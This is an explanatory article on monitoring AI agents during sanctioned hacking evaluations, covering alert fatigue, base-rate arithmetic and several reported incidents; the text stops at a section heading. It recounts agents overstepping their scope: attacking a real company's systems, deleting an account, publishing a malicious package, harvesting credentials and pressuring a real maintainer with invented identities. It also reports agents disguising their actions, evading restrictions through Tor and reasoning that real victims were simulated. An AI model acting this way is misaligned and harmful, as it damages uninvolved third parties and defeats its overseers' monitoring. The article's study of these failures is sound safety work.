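# Alert Fatigue and Missed Harm When Monitoring AI Agents on Sanctioned Attack Tasks

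## Agents that are asked to attack, and who watches them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps: it runs a command, reads the result and picks the next command. The companies that build these models, and the government institutes that test them, routinely tell agents to hack into computers set up for that purpose. These are sanctioned attack tasks because the operator permits the attack. Each task's scope is the set of targets, actions and network locations it permits. An action is out of scope if it goes after anything else or uses a means the task does not allow, and its victim may be a real person or company. Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents in their own tests had gone after real targets.

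Somebody has to notice when this happens, but during a sanctioned attack task the alert "this agent is attacking a computer" is constantly true and almost never matters. People who receive many such alerts may start to respond more slowly, look less closely or stop responding, which is called alert fatigue. It is one of several reasons people watching a test can miss real harm, and it is easy to blame for failures that had other causes.

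### Why anyone runs these tests

A developer needs to know what a model can do before releasing it, because that determines which safeguards to use. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives this as the reason for the company's programme, which began in February 2025 with 40 hacking exercises. AISI has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023 to find risks before they reach the public.

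Most of the exercises are capture-the-flag tasks, a format that human hackers use for training and competition. The agent is given a fictional scenario and told that a piece of secret text, the flag, is on another machine on the network. It has to break in and retrieve the text by any method it can find. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on AI risks, also uses these tasks as its core method for judging how much a model would help an attacker. Models have become much better at them. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could finish an expert-level task before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them.

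A single task of this kind tests one skill, whereas a real intruder has to string dozens of steps together. To test whether agents can do that, evaluators build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers and services with weaknesses planted along a path. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one such range, "The Last Ones", as a corporate network of about 20 machines in four segments. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI found that a later version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from Fudan University, offers eight more ranges with 156 internal machines.

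As of July 2026, AISI's ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize agents for setting off alarms. An agent on such a range therefore has no reason to avoid detection. It can scan everything and try every password, so an ordinary intrusion detector monitoring the range will produce a very large number of correct detections.

### Why the filters are off and the internet is sometimes on

Released models usually ship with cyber classifiers, which are filters that block hacking-related requests and outputs. Evaluators switch them off because otherwise the test would mostly measure the filters. OpenAI says in its technical report on the July incident that it turns off the production classifiers when it runs ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, to estimate the model's maximum ability. AISI has the developers' permission to do the same.

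Leaving the classifiers on as a safeguard would not work either. In September 2026 Anthropic ran three of its classifiers over the records of capture-the-flag runs that had gone out of scope. Every classifier triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), on the system prompt and instructions, probably because those describe an attack. A classifier that triggers on the assignment would stop a well-behaved run as quickly as a harmful one. Anthropic says it does not use these classifiers in its cyber evaluations because of their high flag rate. That leaves the model's safety training, which the models in Anthropic's incidents still had.

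Whoever runs an attack task must also decide whether to give the agent internet access. Most of Anthropic's hacking exercises are supposed to run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no connection to the outside. Some of OpenAI's sandboxed workloads had no internet access, while others could install software through an internal copy of the public package libraries or read web pages through a controlled cache. In the test that led to its incident, AISI deliberately gave the agent access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the agent needed to download tools and that a capable human attacker would have the internet too. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved.

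Open internet access can also distort test results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, searched its old test records and found that models had looked up walkthroughs and answers to capture-the-flag challenges online.

### An ordinary run, step by step

A monitor is any person, rule or model that checks an agent's activity and raises alerts. It can use up to three records. The tool calls are the agent's commands and what the computer returns. The network traffic shows which machine contacted which address, when, and how much data was sent. The chain of thought is the reasoning the agent writes out before it acts.

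A typical capture-the-flag run begins with a prompt, which might tell the agent that it works for a made-up company and that the flag is on one of the company's servers. The agent has a command line, a programming language and perhaps a browser. The prompt matters to a monitor because it may be the only part of the record that states what the agent is allowed to attack. In the Anthropic runs that went wrong, the prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag.

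The agent then scans the network with a program that tries the ports, or numbered entry points, of every machine it can reach. The tool call shows the exact command and the replies. The scan is easy to notice in network traffic because one machine contacts a great many ports in quick succession, a pattern that security staff call a port sweep. In an ordinary office, they would have reason to investigate. In its chain of thought, if there is one, the agent may explain that a certain web server looks old and worth a try.

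Next, the agent breaks in, for example by using a password displayed on a debugging page or by entering database commands into a web form that fails to filter them (SQL injection). The tool calls are the most informative record of this step. The network traffic can be less informative, because a login with a stolen password looks much like any other login and encryption hides the contents. On a cyber range, the agent repeats the scan and the break-in from each machine it captures.

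At the end the agent opens a file, copies the flag and submits it. An outsider reading the log without context would see data theft, but the evaluator counts it as a pass.

Real runs are longer and messier than this. The Anthropic runs that left their scope each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and one reached 1,881 actions. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt at a range.

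The chain of thought is also less complete than the sketch suggests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that models that broke the rules of a hacking task often wrote nothing about the offending action. Claude Opus 4.7, which controls how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any at those moments. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of two OpenAI models, so an outside evaluator may have to work without this record.

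### Who watches

The simplest monitor is a network rule, which fires on a fixed pattern in the traffic, such as a port sweep. It uses little compute and can run all the time, but it doesn't account for what the agent was asked to do. AISI's first warning in July 2026 came from general security monitoring of this sort, which was not designed for evaluations. It detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from.

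A blocking monitor checks each action before it runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one that the company built after its incidents. When it detects an attempt to probe or escape the test environment, or unexpected internet access, it blocks the command, ends the task and alerts a human. Some others, such as the one in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, refuse the action but let the agent try something else. In a capability test, ending the task after a mistaken block means losing a run that the evaluator wanted to measure.

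Offline monitors read the records after a run, so they can't prevent anything, but they can take longer and use more context. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes one. Three language models each receive the full record of a run, a list of known ways to cheat on that test with examples, and a description of the intended solution. Each returns a score for any violation, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. In its published results, CAISI counted a detection when the average confidence reached 5. AISI's offline monitor labels whole runs as well as single actions. Its developers revised it several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against examples people had found by hand. It still misses some cases, so AISI treats its counts as a minimum.

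People also review transcripts. AISI says it does this by hand for all its published capability evaluations. CAISI considered it infeasible to review every transcript by hand because it had run so many models and tests. At that volume, people mostly see what a machine has selected, and the quality of its alerts starts to affect how carefully they read.

Until the summer of 2026, monitoring was limited. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but usually only ran automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now advises outside evaluators to monitor reasoning, actions and traffic continuously, with a monitor that has been given the scope of the task. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests, then announced on 1 October in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that real-time monitoring was in place and most evaluations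 could resume.

### When malice is the assignment

Security monitoring normally assumes that hostile behaviour is rare and unwelcome. An employee's laptop has no reason to sweep ports, so a rule that detects port sweeps is useful. That assumption fails in a sanctioned attack task, where the agent sweeps ports because somebody told it to. If one of the addresses belongs to a real company, the command looks the same apart from the address. Anthropic says that in its July incidents the agents got into real systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, which are also staples of the exercises. A realistic-looking target isn't necessarily a real one, because designers deliberately put realistic details into test ranges. Whether an attack is harmful depends on who owns the target and what the operator allowed, and the technique shows neither.

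A false positive is an alert on activity that was permitted or harmless. Some false positives are mistakes, such as when a rule flags a software update as an attack. Others are benign triggers, where the monitor correctly detects an attack that turns out to be authorised. A more accurate detector reduces only the mistakes. To avoid benign triggers, the monitor needs information about what the agent is authorised to attack.

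A monitor's performance can be measured by its precision, the share of its alerts that point to real harm, and its recall, the share of harmful runs that raise an alert. Suppose 10 runs in a large batch are harmful, and a monitor raises 40 alerts, 8 of them on harmful runs. Its precision is 8 out of 40, or 20%, and its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The monitor missed two harmful runs, and action on the other eight depends on reviewers who also have to look at 32 false alerts.

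### Four ways to miss harm

Harm can go unnoticed because no monitor was running. This is a different problem from alert fatigue, and the remedy is to add monitoring. Anthropic concedes that real-time monitoring of its evaluation logs would have helped it find its incidents sooner. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed the incidents either.

Harm can also be missed when a monitor is running but classes the action as permitted. When Anthropic later tried an offline monitor on one of the harmful runs, the monitor let nearly all of it through because the agent had insisted in writing that everything around it was simulated. Again no alert reached a person, so hiring more reviewers would not have helped.

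In other cases, a person sees the alert but explains it away. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders correctly traced a port sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Anthropic found a similar problem outside live runs. Its reviewers had dismissed some warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

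Finally, the reviewer may open the alert late, skim it or never open it because it arrived among hundreds that did not matter. Only this is alert fatigue in the strict sense. A long queue isn't enough to establish it. In spring 2026, flawed training environments were piling up at Anthropic faster than the company could filter or fix them. That shows a shortage of capacity, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers had grown careless.

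It can be hard to tell whether a reviewer overlooked an alert or explained it away. A reviewer who closes a port-sweep alert in ten seconds may have reasonably concluded that it came from a test, as every earlier sweep had, or may have stopped reading these alerts weeks ago. The ticket looks the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires other evidence, such as how many alerts came before it and whether the reviewer opened the underlying log.

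## When a sanctioned attack becomes real harm

Even a reviewer who reads the log may not be able to tell whether the run did harm. If the log shows an agent typing database commands into a web form and getting back a list of users, the agent could have either made progress towards the flag or stolen a real company's customer data.

Three facts outside the command determine whether an attack is sanctioned or real harm: who owns the target, who authorised the action, and whether the effects reach outsiders, meaning people or organisations with no part in the test. Usually all three support the same conclusion, but they can conflict. A company can hire testers to attack its live systems, so a target can be real and still permitted. An agent that breaks into the machine that keeps its score is attacking the evaluator's property without permission. An attack on a permitted target can also harm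 outsiders if it travels by a route that they use.

An evaluator can authorise attacks only on its own machines and on machines whose owners have agreed. Any other server is out of scope, even if the task prompt never mentions it.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into third parties' systems during exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. The models were told in every prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

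Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. It attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success, then searched for anything else belonging to the company. It found the live web application of a real company with almost the same name. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded every user's email address, read user data, deleted an account and pulled chat histories. It stopped when the application's backend no longer responded. The same company was also attacked in three other runs of the exercise. Anthropic considered this incident the most serious in impact of those it knew about in July.

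This was harmful by all three tests. The company owned the target, nobody there had agreed to the attack, and the data belonged to the company's users. But a monitor that matched targets by name could have missed it, because the target's name was almost the same as the sanctioned target's.

In the less simple Mythos 5 case, the model found setup instructions in the exercise files that told a fictional company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist. The package's name was still free on PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the fictional company to install it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it thought it needed a phone number to get the email address. It tried to pay for a number by using credentials for online payment processors and looking for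 cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a disposable email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that vendor's live database.

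The harm came from uploading the package to PyPI, which belongs to somebody else and where published code runs on the machine of whoever installs it. The intended target was a fictional company that was part of the exercise, and Anthropic thinks that exploiting the missing package may even have been the intended solution. The model did not know that the security vendor existed when it uploaded the package. A reviewer who asked only whom the agent was attacking would have missed the harm, because the intended target was fictional.

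The other two incidents began when the model lost its target. In one, an internal research model was working on a machine when the test environment automatically shut it down after 24 hours. The model scanned roughly 9,000 targets looking for the machine. It used about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It assumed the neighbouring machines were targets that the organisers had set up for other competitors. It tried to get into several and succeeded with one, where it downloaded files and inserted a remote-control script. It stopped after it recognised the name of a real company and declared the company out of scope.

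In the earliest incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke its own target by giving it an address that another machine was already using. It recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to abort, but the command failed because the software running the test was misconfigured. It tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it reached the internet and a third party's machine, where it found a password in a file. With administrator access, it harvested more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to enter, and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget.

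Once the only permitted target is down, almost any further attack is out of scope, regardless of the agent's reasoning. A monitor could detect that the target was down without reading that reasoning. Nobody stopped the agent at that point in either run.

No alert led Anthropic to any of these incidents, and the January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident, and found three of the four the next day among 141,006 runs. That search missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. The fourth incident turned up in August while staff were assembling records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. Anthropic found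 nothing else as severe.

### AISI's open internet test

The internet connection at AISI was deliberate. The institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one and ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. It found 19 out-of-scope actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs, all between 25 and 28 July 2026. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 came from nine of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

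Most of the 19 actions were part of a sustained attempt by Mythos 5 to solve the range through a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software the target is expected to use. It chose a real open-source project on GitHub and studied the people who maintained it. It then submitted a malicious change and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent left public notes offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

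GitHub's restrictions hindered the agent, so it used Tor to get round some of them. The Tor traffic set off the alert on the morning of 28 July. The evaluation team began reviewing the run within minutes, and AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. The response was quick and competent, but the alert had nothing to do with the maintainer and came on the fourth day of the behaviour. If GitHub had not blocked anything, the agent might have had no reason to use Tor.

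The agents were allowed to use the internet, and AISI had not told them to avoid real people or social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). It had thought such instructions unnecessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI doesn't consider this a full explanation, because agents also went out of scope in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

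The task's list of things that were out of scope did not include the maintainer. When researchers later asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it occasionally cited this omission as a sign that he or she was part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody would expect such a list to name an unrelated person. Because a list of exclusions can't name everything, an agent that wants a way in can read an omission as permission. A list of permitted targets avoids this ambiguity because anything it omits is out of scope.

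The AISI case differs from Anthropic's in its effects. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who suspected that the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found some limited effects but no real-world harm, though it conceded that in several instances harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant. The actions were still out of scope. In a later set of simulated tests, Järviniemi and colleagues treated creating an account under a false name on a public site as the first step that has an effect outside the test. An agent that only reads about a third party, or works out an attack on its own machine, has not yet affected anyone. A monitor therefore has a period in which the agent's aim is visible and nobody has been harmed.

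Ciaran Martin, who founded and led the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic connected its tests to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. He thought the failure they shared was a lack of monitoring. This is slightly less true of AISI, whose general security monitoring did raise the alert. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI also went back through about 40,000 older transcripts, close to four million messages, for similar behaviour it might have missed.

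### Real is not the same as unauthorised

Opus 4.7 wrote in its chain of thought that it had reached a real website with real users, but it carried on. To find out what would have stopped it, Anthropic replayed parts of the run, changing one thing each time, and measured how often the model still acted against the real company.

| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned, or tried to bypass a login | Total |
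|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| A domain record showing a business several years old | 50% | 16.7% | about 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| An operator's message prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. If there were 48 samples per condition, as the percentages suggest, the gap between 69% and 67% is a single sample. The notice cut the total by two thirds and almost eliminated the more aggressive actions, though the model still browsed public pages and queried some of the company's interfaces. The operator's message stopped all of this activity, including the browsing and queries.

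Anthropic paused the transcript at various points during the attack and asked the model whether the target was a real operating company. It said yes 89% of the time. When asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it said yes 75% of the time. Its most common explanation was that a real company had made an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise, but its only evidence was the similar name and the fact that it could reach the site. When asked who exactly had given permission, and whether that covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no such permission. Without such questions, its reasoning questioned ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of replays.

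Mythos 5 confused the same two questions the other way round. Opus 4.7 assumed that a real company must have agreed to take part, whereas Mythos 5 assumed that a person it was attacking could not be real. Both assumptions allowed the model to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues collected the reasons Mythos 5 gave for saying that the GitHub maintainer was simulated. It argued in 17% of its answers that a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on a third party, so the maintainer could not be one. It argued in 34% that the exercise had to be solvable, so anyone who stood in the way must be part of it. Both arguments assume that the attack was the intended route, which is the point in question.

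A monitor also has to determine whether the target is real and whether the attack is authorised. It can partly check whether a target is real by looking up who registered a domain or which network an address belongs to. Only the operator's instructions show what is authorised, and the prompts in Anthropic's incidents were so open-ended that a monitor that had read them would still have had to guess.

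Neither question is enough alone. On AISI's ranges the agents had permission to fetch tools from the internet, so a monitor that flagged every contact with a real system would have raised many alerts about downloads. A monitor that checked only for permission, and accepted the agent's claim to have it, would have let Opus 4.7 through most of the time. A monitor that checked both ownership and permission, but only for the intended target, would have passed the PyPI package, because Mythos 5 meant it for a company that was part of the exercise. To catch that case, the monitor would also need to check who else could run the code.

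### How far a ban goes

The evidence from Mythos 5 gives reason to doubt that agents stop when told to, despite the 0% in the replay.

Anthropic replayed the PyPI run with an added message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the message came immediately before its next step, 55% when one step of its own work came in between, and 40% when three steps did. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's recent activity outweighs a slightly earlier instruction. These runs lasted for hundreds or thousands of actions, so the stop rate fell by more than half over a very small part of a run.

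Telling the model that its target was real worked only if the statement was unambiguous. Just before the model committed to publishing the package, more realistic security certificates and similar cues raised the share of samples in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in roughly 45% of samples either way. A flat statement that the host was live on the public internet, and not a replica, stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of those replays it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

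AISI ran a similar experiment on its own incident. When an agent's history grows too long for the model to process, the system replaces it with a summary (compaction). Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change, removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program made up the results of its commands so that nothing could reach the internet. They also asked the model about the situation separately.

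After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 additions in place, it continued the attack in every sample. The researchers then added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They note that operators would normally put such an instruction in the prompt and not in a summary of earlier work, so this may not have been the strongest form of the ban. Opus 4.7, which stopped completely, is a different model and received its ban as a direct message. The two results are compatible, but together they give little reason to rely on a ban as the only barrier.

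Mythos 5 was one of several models with a gap between their answers and their actions. Six of the seven models in AISI's main comparison often attacked when, if asked, they said this would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were the only models that still showed a clear gap.

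Asking an agent whether it is about to hurt someone is therefore not a dependable check, even if its answer is correct. Reading its chain of thought can also fail, because the agent often attacks without reasoning about harm there. Depending on the model, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which the model attacked. A monitor searching the remaining runs for signs of hesitation would have found none.

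### Why Anthropic changed its mind

In its July report, Anthropic judged the three incidents it then knew of to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It argued that the evaluators had wrongly told the models they had no internet access. A model that then meets what looks like a real company can reasonably assume it is part of the exercise, especially since cyber ranges are full of realistic details. The models kept to their assigned task and pursued no goal of their own. The newest of the three models, the internal research model, stopped when it recognised a real company, which Anthropic took as a cautiously hopeful sign.

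By 9 September, Anthropic no longer held that view and had found two faults in the models themselves. One was what it called biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way justifies going on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep working at the task even when this could do harm. The company also said that in July, in its hurry to disclose, it had made claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

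To check the model's own account, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from its incident one at a time, without the surrounding story, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs real, so the model could read the evidence. During the incident, however, it had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions.

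The timing also casts doubt on an honest misunderstanding, which should have weakened as signs of the real internet accumulated. Instead, the misunderstanding grew stronger. Soon after Mythos 5 settled on the PyPI plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers to inserted questions, but by the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero. When the model admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it stopped or limited what it was doing only 7% of the time. In 56% of cases, it took the admission back.

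The hopeful sign from July also looked weaker after further testing. When researchers replayed the internal model's run from the point where it had recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. A small chance of stopping at each point could still add up to a likely stop over a long run, but Anthropic doesn't know whether it would. Anthropic also searched the models' internal activity for doubts they had not expressed and found some hints, which it considers inconclusive.

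These methods have weaknesses. In a replay, the model continues from a transcript in which it has often already done something harmful, which may make further harm more likely. Anthropic also used other language models to grade most of the results and could not check them all by hand. The company is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage, and most of the evidence for biased reasoning comes from such comparisons.

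Anthropic stands by its July explanation and still believes that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. One set of its replays supports treating operational failures as an important cause. When the instructions allowed the internal model to end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task in every replay within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to end its task eight times, but the command it used did not work.

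AISI's follow-up reached a similar verdict on its own incident. Järviniemi and colleagues call the fault motivated reasoning, for two reasons. First, Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability can't be the explanation. Second, every invalid justification they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas honest errors should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. For example, in 90% of its answers the model cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a staged target, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. Anthropic examined the same transcripts independently and in October described the model's conduct as severe overreach and dishonesty (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*).

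Neither organisation has established where the fault comes from. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they had no access to the training data. Anthropic had access and found no single cause. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic released the version without those exercises, which staff had found more usable, but now calls leaving them out a mistake.

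To see how common the behaviour is, AISI put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a stated target and nearby third parties that were tempting to attack. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four models in 1% or fewer. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model wrote, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated. When Opus 5 held back, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, whereas Mythos 5 was usually stopped by a practical obstacle, such as a test for human users that kept it from opening an account.

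Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better, at 0% to 1%. They were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement comes from behaving better and how much from recognizing the test more often.

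## Why false alarms outnumber real harm

If newer models really do leave their scope in 1% of runs or fewer, a smaller share of alerts will point to real harm, even if the monitors stay the same. This is because there will be less harm to find but just as many harmless runs that can set off false alarms.

### From base rate to precision

A monitor's precision depends on its recall (r), the share of runs that are harmful (the base rate, b), and the share of harmless runs that raise an alert (the false-positive rate, f).

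Out of N runs, b × N are harmful, and r × b × N of those raise an alert. The other (1 − b) × N are harmless, and f × (1 − b) × N of those raise an alert too. Precision is the real alerts divided by all the alerts, and N cancels out:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, applied to alerts. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that trigger an alert. It is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false, which can be close to 100% even when the false-positive rate is 2%.

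Suppose a monitor with 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate had watched two real sets of runs. AISI found 10 harmful runs among the 122 in its July test, and Anthropic found 6 among the 141,006 it first reviewed.

| | AISI's runs | Anthropic's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs found | 10 of 122 | 6 of 141,006 |
| Expected real alerts | 9.5 | 5.7 |
| Expected false alerts | 2.2 | 2,820 |
| Precision | 81% | 0.2% |

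A reviewer at AISI who opened five alerts would find about four harmful runs, while a reviewer at Anthropic would have to open about 500 alerts to find one.

Reducing false positives would help Anthropic's reviewer far more than improving recall. Cutting the false-positive rate by 90% would raise precision from 0.20% to 2%, while perfect recall would raise it only to 0.21%. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could flag only about one in 25,000 harmless runs. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because a monitor that never raised an alert would classify 99.996% of these runs correctly.

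Both base rates count only the harm that somebody found, and Anthropic later found a seventh harmful run that its first search had missed. But even if that search had found only one in ten of the harmful runs, making the true total 60, precision for Anthropic would still be only 2%.

The two sets of runs also differ too much to show which organisation's testing was more dangerous. AISI's runs came from a single test with deliberate internet access, while Anthropic's came from many exercises and included every run in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. AISI counted even failed attempts against real people and organisations, whereas Anthropic counted runs in which the model got into somebody's system.

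A monitor's precision is hard to interpret without the base rate of harm, which varied between models even within AISI's test. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs, while the other six models together did so in 1 of 79. The same monitor would have had a precision of about 93% on Mythos 5 and 38% on the rest. On a test set in which half the runs were harmful, its precision would have been 98%.

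### Axelsson's argument

Computer security had this problem long before anyone tested AI agents. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, a person who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

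Axelsson imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. He grouped the records in tens, which gave 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions, or a base rate of one in 50,000. Anthropic's base rate, one in 23,500, is only about twice as high.

Suppose the detector catches every intrusion. If it wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000, it produces about one false alarm a day, and two thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it produces 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are real. Recall affects this share much less. At the lower false-positive rate, 58% of alarms would still be real even if the detector caught only 70% of intrusions. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector's performance.

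One security officer could in principle investigate every alarm on such a small network, but Axelsson believed the officer would soon learn to ignore them because of the low precision. He had no experiments on intrusion detection to support this, so he relied on research from power stations, paper mills and other plants, which seemed to indicate that most operators would have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its alerts were false. His arithmetic does not depend on this claim about operators.

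Axelsson compared his requirement with the test results published at the time. Several detectors had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, though a few of the best came close to meeting it. He suspected that one major test had overstated the detectors' accuracy because its organisers had varied the attacks, but not the harmless traffic, between the practice and test data. The detectors therefore never had to handle unfamiliar harmless activity. A monitor tuned on last month's hacking exercises could test well for the same reason, then overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms when a new exercise begins.

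More than twenty years later, Erbacher wrote in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) that the base-rate fallacy was still in effect and that it was still unclear what counts as a low false-alarm rate.

In an earlier version of his paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson warned designers against any rule with even a remote chance of firing on harmless activity. Few rules for spotting attacks could meet that standard on a sanctioned attack task.

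### Why moving the threshold doesn't help

In a model from signal detection theory, a monitor gives every run a suspicion score. The scores of harmless runs form one bell curve, and those of harmful runs form another, centered on a higher score. The monitor's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, assuming both curves are equally wide. The monitor raises an alert when a run's score is above a set threshold.

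An operator can change the threshold, but improving the sensitivity requires a better monitor or better information. The monitor in the example, with 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, has a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.7. To reduce the 2,820 false alerts, an operator could raise the threshold until the monitor flagged only one in 10,000 harmless runs. False alerts would fall to about 14, but recall would fall to 49%, so the monitor would miss about three of the six harmful runs.

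A detector of malicious behaviour may well have a high d′ in an ordinary office, but on a sanctioned attack task the harmless runs are also full of attacks. If an agent does the same things to a real company that other agents do to practice targets, the two curves coincide and d′ is zero. The monitor then flags the same share of harmful and permitted runs at any threshold. To catch 95% of the harmful runs, it has to flag 95% of all runs. If the operator raises the threshold until the monitor flags only 2% of the permitted runs, it will probably catch none of the six harmful ones.

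Harmful runs may look slightly worse than permitted ones, for example because the agent deletes a user's account along the way, but this difference helps a monitor only a little. With a d′ of 0.5, the monitor would still have to flag 87% of the permitted runs to catch 95% of the harmful ones.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged run is harmful are the odds before the alert multiplied by r / f. For the monitor with 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, this ratio is 47.5, so an alert makes harm much more likely, but harm is still unlikely if the base rate is tiny. When d′ is zero, the ratio is 1, and the reviewer learns nothing from the alert about whether the run is harmful.

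### What a signal tied to scope changes

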